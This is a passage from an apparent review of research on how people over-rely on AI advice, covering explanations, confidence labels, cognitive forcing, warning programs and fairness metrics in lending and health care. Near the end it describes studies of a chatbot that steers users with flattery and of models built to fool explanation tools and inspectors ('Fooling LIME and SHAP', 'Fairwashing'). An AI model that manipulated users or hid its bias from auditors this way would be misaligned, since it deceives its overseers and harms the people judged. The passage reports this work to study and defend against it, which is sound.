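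Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The AI named an exit and, for some participants, explained its answer by marking a path. Tracing a marked path takes much less effort than solving a difficult maze, and a path that runs through a wall must be wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes but made no difference in easy ones, where people could check the exit almost as quickly without them. People also relied less on wrong advice when explanations were easier to follow and when a right answer earned them more money.

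Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful for decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's advice. A path drawn through a maze lets a person check the solution, but a bar chart showing that an applicant's income raised a credit score by 0.30 does not help a loan officer judge whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld believe that most decisions are hard to verify whatever explanation the system provides, which would account for the disappointing averages.

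If they are right, an explanation can be faithful or useful for checking without being both. A mathematician can verify a theorem using a proof written afterwards, even if its author first guessed the theorem. Similarly, a language model's written reasons might help a user check its answer even if the model did not use those reasons to reach it. But someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was actually based on.

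People can also verify the facts in an explanation without being able to judge its conclusion. A buyer can use a photograph to confirm the scratched car door listed in the AI's explanation and still not know whether €9,000 is a fair price. This may be why the explanations in the used-car experiment did not help people catch errors. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that the explanations described how the model reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car.

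### Testing the idea on logic questions and factual claims

Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped with one task but not another. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, which compared separate groups of students, those who read the AI's written explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. That was the lowest correction rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

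In a further experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions each. The AI was right about six of the ten.

| Help the students received | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's answer and an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

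Students who read the AI's explanations improved in both respects and were more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. This fits the idea that explanations help by making answers easier to check. An LSAT question and its explanation are both arguments in words, so a reader can compare each step with the text and may notice one that does not follow. A reader checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate it back into shapes and positions.

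The two tasks are hard to compare because they used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may also have differed. Each LSAT group had only 20 students. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question, even when experts wrote them, though the newer model may have produced better explanations. The result is an important exception to the general pattern, but it needs repeating with more people.

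If checking is what matters, giving people the underlying evidence should help at least as much as explaining the advice. In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

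Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how well they did this. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to external sources. Here, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, probably in part because the documents were on the same page. A small reduction in effort may therefore have made people much more likely to look at the evidence.

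Participants sometimes read the explanation instead of all the documents. Those given a written explanation opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those without one. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, since reliance was similar in all three groups. But an explanation that misrepresented the documents could be more dangerous for people who no longer opened them.

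The experiment supports the account based on checking but does not prove it. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment could not measure how much difference it made. The researchers had also introduced a time limit and changed the question after early participants concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Participants' checking was also sometimes superficial. The documents did not name their sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

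Making checking easy may not be enough if people find the explanation convincing. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate how suitable six job applicants were, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a program's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five qualifications had affected the score.

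The researchers designed the charts to expose the inaccurate scores. In one case, the chart showed the applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV on the same page showed that it was above average. Participants could notice the error by comparing the two. Yet those who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who saw none. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw charts also felt they understood the program better.

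Participants in both groups moved away from the wrong scores, so they were not following the program blindly. Because they gave ratings on a scale, the experiment could detect a partial influence that a yes-or-no decision would have hidden. The cost-benefit account fits the result if participants saw little to gain from comparing the chart with the CV. But they may also have compared the two and still given the program's score some weight, perhaps assuming that it had information about grades that they lacked. In that case, making the comparison easier would not help.

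### Laypeople, experts and higher stakes

Most of the evidence comes from laypeople with little at stake. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had novices as participants. The people who judged used cars for Mishra and colleagues received £2.50 for about 17 minutes' work and faced no consequences for overpricing a car. They also never found out which of their answers were right, whereas someone who uses a system at work may gradually learn where it fails.

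According to the cost-benefit account, people should check more when the stakes are higher, and larger payments did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments. But professionals often have many more cases and less time for each, which makes checking harder. It is therefore hard to predict from these experiments whether explanations would help more or less in a hospital or a bank.

Expertise should make explanations easier to check. A mechanic can quickly tell whether an explanation about rust makes sense, while a layperson might have to look it up. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars rejected wrong advice somewhat more often. But experts may also be more reluctant to accept help, like the professional forecasters who discounted an algorithm's advice.

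*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study of experts. It covers 23 experienced players in 24 competitive quiz matches. In one part of each match, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI programs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players knew the game well and wanted to win, so they had more reason to think about the advice than most participants in laboratory studies.

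The teams' first answers were correct 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were correct 81.7% of the time. They kept 98.0% of their correct first answers. Choosing one of the two AI programs at random would have given the correct answer 59.4% of the time. Always knowing which program to believe would have raised that to 77.6%, below the teams' final accuracy. In a few cases, the teams found the correct answer after discussion although neither they nor the programs had given it at first.

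Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one match, one program gave the players' answer with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second program's answer, which was correct, because its explanation quoted the question. Fok and Weld would expect this kind of explanation to help because a player can check a quoted clue immediately.

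The researchers did not randomly assign explanations, so they cannot show that the cited clues caused the better decisions. Programs that cited clues may have been more accurate, or may have cited them more often on easier questions. Explanations were also rarely the main influence on a decision. From recordings of the matches, the researchers found that teams based 4.4% of their decisions on an explanation, 54.8% on agreement between AI answers and 35.0% on their own knowledge.

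Experts, like the car buyers, could be misled when a program agreed with them. When one program repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found the strongest teams particularly susceptible, apparently because they were too confident in their first answers.

The players were not especially good at recognising which explanations deserved their trust. Gor and colleagues compared which features of explanations went with right answers and which went with players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were good signs that an answer was right, but players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or used words similar to the question's. Only one feature, how well the explanation tied its answer to the clues, ranked highly for both. A program could therefore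 win players over by adding quotations, even if they had little to do with why its answer was right.

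## Other ways to correct over-reliance and under-reliance

Designers can also change something other than the explanation, such as how the system shows its certainty or when its advice appears. Some of these changes reduce over-reliance, but most take people more time or effort, and tests of the same remedy often produce conflicting results.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the system's stated probability that its output is correct. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the system is right, so that nine in ten of the outputs marked 90% are correct. To check this, engineers group outputs with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

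ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, and N is the total number of outputs. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and reports 95% confidence in 600 of its answers and 70% confidence in the other 400. If 90% of the first group and 70% of the second are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or three percentage points.

Calibrated confidence scores can still fail to show users which answers to check. A program that is right 75% of the time could give every answer a score of 75% and be perfectly calibrated. Scores help only if they also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

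Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right in ten puzzles. Its confidence label matched its answer in eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed in seven and was medium in five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with matching labels and by 2 points with reversed ones.

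Reversed confidence labels led people to accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice. Automation bias rose from 0.14 with matching labels to 0.46 with reversed ones, on a scale where 1 means that people who start with the right answer give it up for wrong advice as often as they keep it. A similar measure of how often people rejected right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so people rejected most of the right answers marked "low confidence".

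Real confidence scores probably couldn't achieve the full 20-point gain, because even calibrated outputs marked 90% are wrong one time in ten, whereas in this experiment a matching "high" label was always on a right answer. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The harm from misleading labels is the more useful finding, because users may not notice it. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), but whether the labels matched made little difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its scores to please users would therefore have a reason to inflate them.

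Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating the system's confidence sometimes made users more accurate, because people interpret probabilities poorly. But this remedy is risky, since it also makes the system's wrong answers more persuasive.

Tests of other confidence displays have had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed a model more when its confidence score was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. A low score prompts people to use their own judgement, which helps only if they know something that the model does not. Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on reliance.

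*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six decision aids with 108 people who planned meals for diabetics. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers when the AI was right, and gave up 94 of their 203 right answers when it was wrong. In the cases where the advice could change the result, they were therefore about as likely to be misled as helped. Each participant then received one of the aids. The group that saw the AI's confidence next to their own became more accurate, while the groups that answered reflective questions or gave the AI feedback showed no detectable improvement. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment can't reliably rank the aids.

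### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, to see the advice, people had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

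When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers matched its choice under the ordinary designs, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share of correct answers in these cases from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI help got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing must therefore have made them less accurate when the AI was right, and the averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) makes the same criticism. Forcing may still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

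Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they liked and trusted them only slightly less, by amounts that could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Forcing also seemed to be more helpful for people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient alone, so whether forcing helped one group more depends on the measure.

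De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tried a different form of forcing in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), giving people only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A good explanation can make the answers in both tasks easy to check, so withholding part of it may have made checking harder.

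### Whether the person or the machine answers first

Asking people to answer before they see the advice is a simple kind of forcing. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps. About 300 people judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half recorded their own prediction first.

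Those who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of following wrong advice, which would raise a rate of 40% to about 51%. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's answer. The task may also explain why the result differs from Buçinca's. Someone who has studied a photograph of a meal can see that the AI missed the rice, but a student's grades and family background don't make an AI's mistake so easy to see. A person who is still unsure after studying them may welcome the AI's answer. Expertise could matter too, since an earlier study found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less when they had to decide first.

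*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. One group saw the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. For both groups, the program could also produce a table showing where its analysis and the doctor's agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

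| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, although the AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial shows that doctors can benefit from good advice in either order. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the AI scored higher than the doctors and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so doctors who copied it would have done about as well.

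The doctors also influenced the AI. When they answered first, they pasted their answers into the program, which was supposed to ignore them while it did its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The program should finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, because a second opinion that partly repeats the first is a poor check on it.

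Answering first may not protect people even when they are right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

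In the last block, participants who had to judge first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided judgements had not become worse, so they were abandoning right answers. Their self-confidence had fallen faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they took disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

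Real systems seldom fail this completely, and the pictures in the last block did not match the sounds, which may have confused people. Still, the experiment shows a weakness in the remedy, since a first answer helps only if the person is willing to defend it. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and manufacturers monitor accuracy too, because they can see patterns across thousands of cases that a single doctor would miss.

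### Warnings from another program

A second program can check the first and warn the user. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a trial of this approach, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was on medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

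According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a site that lists medical trials, three language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

The intervention may have corrected the doctors' bias, or it may only have given them a second opinion. The doctors with the traffic light had information about each case that the others lacked. A doctor could have scored higher without thinking harder, by relying on three more models and ignoring every recommendation marked red. To separate the two effects, researchers could give both groups the models' ratings but show only one group the traffic light. They would also need to test the general accuracy figure separately.

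A good second opinion helps patients whether or not it changes how the doctor thinks. When the second opinion is wrong, a doctor who examines the case more carefully may still catch the error, while one who follows the opinion will not. *Do as AI say* found that doctors often failed to reject wrong advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human colleague.

Planted errors are also an easy test for the light, because the rating models had no part in making them. Real mistakes may be ones that all the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. For two related models from Meta, the rate was 97%. GPT-5.1, one of the three models in the registered plan, also gave the advice, so it would be especially likely to miss its own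 mistakes.

Warnings can reduce over-reliance without making people more alert to manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics. Without warnings, they followed its steering 71.7% of the time. The rate fell to 53.7% when a second program displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation, although people did not report noticing more manipulation. Requiring people to write a response to the warning gave no detectable further benefit. The paper describes the warning program as a second layer of persuasion and recommends independent audits, since a company could use the same method to steer people for its own purposes.

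### Training people to expect errors

Training can let people see the system fail before they depend on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. Those who experienced some of its errors during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Such training has to be realistic, since too many staged failures could teach people to ignore a good system.

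The wording of a warning also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people doing a medical task the same information as either the AI's accuracy (for example, "90% right") or its risk of error ("10% wrong"). Emphasising the risk did more to stop people from adopting the AI's errors. Such a warning takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including even if its effect is modest.

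General courses on AI are a weaker safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had received AI training still did worse when researchers planted errors in the model's advice. A course on how language models work may not teach doctors to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

### Letting the system abstain

A system can also withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. If p is the probability that its answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of handing the case to a person, including that person's mistakes, it should abstain when

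(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and is right about 95% of 800 easy ones and 60% of 200 hard ones. If staff accept all its answers, 880 will be right. If it abstains on the hard scans and staff get 70% of those right, the total rises to 900. But if staff get only half of them right, it falls to 860. Abstention helps only if staff are better than the program at the cases it leaves to them. It also needs good confidence scores, because the program will still present its confident mistakes as answers.

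Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) trained a program to decide when a medical AI should defer to doctors. On records from British breast screening, the program would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced doctors' workload by 66%. Because the study used past records, it could not show how doctors would behave if they saw only the cases the AI deferred to them. They might be more careful with those cases, but they would also get less practice with ordinary ones.

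A milder option is for the system to describe a case without recommending anything. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, people kept to the unbiased decisions they made without it. However, people would probably also make less use of an accurate system if it only described cases.

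### Repairing trust after an error

Most of these remedies aim to make people more careful. But people who have seen a good system fail may refuse to use it. One remedy is to give them some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Robots can also try to repair trust by apologising, explaining the error or promising to do better. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested this with 319 people in a virtual office evacuation, after a robot had guided them badly. Apologies and promises worked when the robot gave them while asking people to follow it again, but not when it gave them immediately after the mistake. People may have forgotten the earlier message or given it little weight by the time they had to decide.

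Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that kept making mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, gave an explanation or promised to improve. None of these responses fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was after repeated mistakes. Denials worked worst, and the other three had similar effects.

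Distrust is a reasonable response to a robot that promises to improve and then makes another mistake. Trust repair is useful when people have become too distrustful, for example because they do not know that an engineer has fixed the fault. If nobody has fixed it, a successful apology encourages over-reliance. An explanation can be more useful than an apology even when it restores less trust. For example, a warehouse worker who learns that a robot misreads damaged labels can keep using it for boxes with intact labels.

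### When the friction wears off

Almost all of this evidence comes from short experiments. The meal task took about 15 minutes, and the sessions in Everett's trial lasted an hour. People may stop and think the first time they see a warning but dismiss it automatically after a month.

Warnings in other fields suggest that this is likely. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded security warnings on their phones less and less over three weeks. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In a 2006 review of prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, though they were right to ignore some because they were irrelevant. *Who Does What* mentions the same "alert fatigue" as a possible problem for cognitive forcing.

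People can also get around a forcing step. An employee who has to answer before seeing the advice can enter anything and wait for the program's answer, just as some drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel to get past a system that checks for their hands. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Researchers can exclude such participants, but a hospital or bank bears the consequences of decisions by employees who click through a task. It may also remove the step if staff complain or work slows down.

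Trust and automation bias may change over months of use, and *MDEF-AI* notes that a leading model of how clinicians adopt AI leaves this out. An organisation that introduces one of these remedies would therefore have to keep testing whether it still works. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A bank could similarly mix old applications with known outcomes into a loan officer's work and give wrong advice on some of them, as long as no decision about a real applicant depended on it.

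## Fairness and what explanations reveal of it

Even if a bank's staff catch many of a credit model's errors, the rest may fall mostly on one group of applicants. People who call such a system unfair may be objecting to its outcomes or to its procedure. Researchers call outcomes distributively fair if benefits and mistakes are spread evenly across groups. A procedure is fair if it follows acceptable rules, such as using relevant information and treating everyone consistently. Perceived fairness is what people believe about the outcomes or the procedure, and those beliefs can be mistaken.

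A bank that never looks at gender may refuse reliable women far more often than reliable men if it penalises career breaks. Its procedure still seems fair because it ignores gender, and customers who know this may consider it fair.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

Suppose a lender that specialises in risky loans uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. There are at least three ways to check whether it treats two groups equally:

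- **Equal selection rates:** the lender refuses the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the model wrongly flags the same share of reliable applicants in each group (the false positive rate) and correctly flags the same share of future defaulters (the true positive rate).
- **Equal predictive value:** a flag is equally likely to be right in each group. The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV.

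A reliable applicant cares most about error rates, because they determine the risk of a wrongful refusal. A loan officer may care more about predictive value, because a flag should mean the same thing for every applicant. Requiring equal selection rates takes no account of who would repay, so it makes more sense for deciding who sees a job advertisement than who gets a loan.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these measures are linked:

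false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who would default. Multiplying p by the true positive rate gives the share of the group that the model flags correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that ratio gives the share it flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who would repay, gives the false positive rate.

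The table applies the formula to two groups with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Share refused | 50% | 20% |

The model catches defaulters equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally accurate, but it refuses reliable applicants from group A four times as often as those from group B. The lender could equalise the false positive rates by refusing another 120 reliable applicants from group B, but then only half of the flags in group B would be right, and nobody in group A would be better off. A more accurate model would help more, because it would wrongly refuse fewer applicants in both groups.

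Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

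Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They wanted a given score to mean the same risk in each group, future reoffenders to have the same average score in each group, and people who would not reoffend to have the same average score in each group. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to human judgement as well as to software.

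This result shows only that some gap must exist. The actual gap may be much larger than necessary, so the result doesn't justify every disparity. The base rates may also be wrong. Data on reoffending usually record new arrests, so if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the data will exaggerate that group's base rate.

### Disparities in care, mortgages and pedestrian detection

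Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a fault of this kind in a commercial program that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program scored patients by the predicted cost of their care. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race, so the program looked fair as a predictor of costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so costs understated their needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

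The developer confirmed the finding on its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a score that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

The evidence on mortgages is more disputed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues studied US loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed against default, so lenders had little reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Their 2019 working paper reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on home purchase loans, and that algorithmic lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. The 2022 published version still found higher rates for minority borrowers, but lowered the estimated total cost from $765 million a year to just over $450 million and found that the gap on these guaranteed loans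 was about as large at online lenders as at others.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) doubt that such gaps show discrimination. In their data on another kind of government-backed mortgage, minority borrowers paid higher interest rates but less upfront, and lenders offered everyone the same trade-off between the two. Comparing only interest rates would have missed the difference in upfront charges.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on photographs of streets in Europe and the United States. On average, the programs missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, probably partly because children take up less of the picture. The programs missed women and men about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

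The results for skin tone changed between versions of the paper. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites it under its original title, which began "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street". The original version reported a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. In the revised version, the programs missed 29.7% of dark-skinned and 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of the eight programs missed light-skinned pedestrians significantly more often. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) had found consistently worse detection of people with darker skin, but Li and colleagues note that it tested only two programs on one set of images.

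These figures don't measure how often a driverless car would miss a child. The programs processed single photographs, whereas a car records a pedestrian in many successive images and may also have radar or laser sensors. The gap between children and adults is still a good reason for manufacturers to test their complete systems on both.

### What one person's reasons leave out

Explaining one patient's score would not have exposed the fault in the hospital program. The explanation might have accurately listed the past costs and diagnoses that affected the score, but the fault lay in what the score predicted. The researchers could find it only by comparing the illnesses of many patients with similar scores.

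Proxies also make discrimination hard to see in an explanation. A proxy is an input that partly reveals a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnicity. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, so a model that never receives anyone's ethnicity can still disadvantage an ethnic group. An explanation that gives the applicant's postcode as the reason for a refusal looks neutral unless the reader knows which ethnic groups live there.

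Suppose a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had owed €6,000 instead of €12,000. This may be true, but she can't learn from it whether the bank would have lent to a man who owed €12,000. A counterfactual that changed only her gender would answer that question and could expose direct discrimination. It would not reveal discrimination if the model had no gender input and relied on a proxy for gender.

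The bank also decides which counterfactual to show. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have been enough, instead of saying that someone from that group would have received the loan. Both statements may be true of the model, but only the one about the group gives the applicant grounds to complain of discrimination.

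Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people notice and correct bias. They had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants and, for others, the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how each input had affected the prediction.

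Charts that showed gender lowered participants' ratings of the model's fairness by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, while charts that showed the university, a proxy for gender, had no detectable effect on the ratings. Both kinds of chart reduced the share of women who participants predicted would repay on time, by 13 percentage points with gender and 7 with the university. Many participants who could see that the model used gender must therefore have followed its predictions anyway. Some who saw the university instead adopted the model's view as their own, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

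The charts also made predictions more accurate, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid on time less often. Participants who treated men and women more equally therefore lost some accuracy.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model predicted repayment much less often for women than for men. They also told some of those with the proxy model which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had seen charts, the two disclosures together raised positive predictions for women by 10 percentage points. But people who had the charts and both disclosures were not detectably fairer than people who had none of these, so the disclosures may only have undone the harm from the charts.

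### Explanations built to hide discrimination

Goyal's charts reported accurately what the model did. A dishonest company could build a model that produces misleading ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods run the model on altered copies of a case. These copies often look unlike any real person, so a second program can learn to recognise them. The company can then combine two models:

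- For a real applicant, use the discriminatory model.
- For an altered copy, use a harmless model.

An inspector who runs LIME or SHAP on this combination mostly gets an explanation of the harmless model. In one test, Slack and colleagues used records of 1,000 German loan applicants to combine a model that decided only by gender with a harmless one that used loan payments as a share of income. The explanations generally pointed to the loan payments instead of gender. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but an inspector can also avoid the problem by comparing the decisions for real men and women. The difference would be obvious, because the model has to discriminate against real applicants to serve its purpose.

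Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can also mislead inspectors without changing its model. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for short lists of readable rules that could pass as an explanation of the model. It gives each list a penalty, and the company can pick from those with the lowest:

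(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The company sets β and λ. A higher β favours rules that treat the groups more equally, while a higher λ favours shorter lists.

A simple list of rules used to explain a model can match it closely and still conceal all of its bias. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A list that reverses 50 of the men's approvals and 50 of the women's refusals would approve 250 of each. It would agree with the model on 90% of applicants, yet show no gap in approval rates. A company that publishes how often such a list agrees with its model would therefore also have to show that the disagreements do not favour one group.

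### How explanations change judgements of fairness

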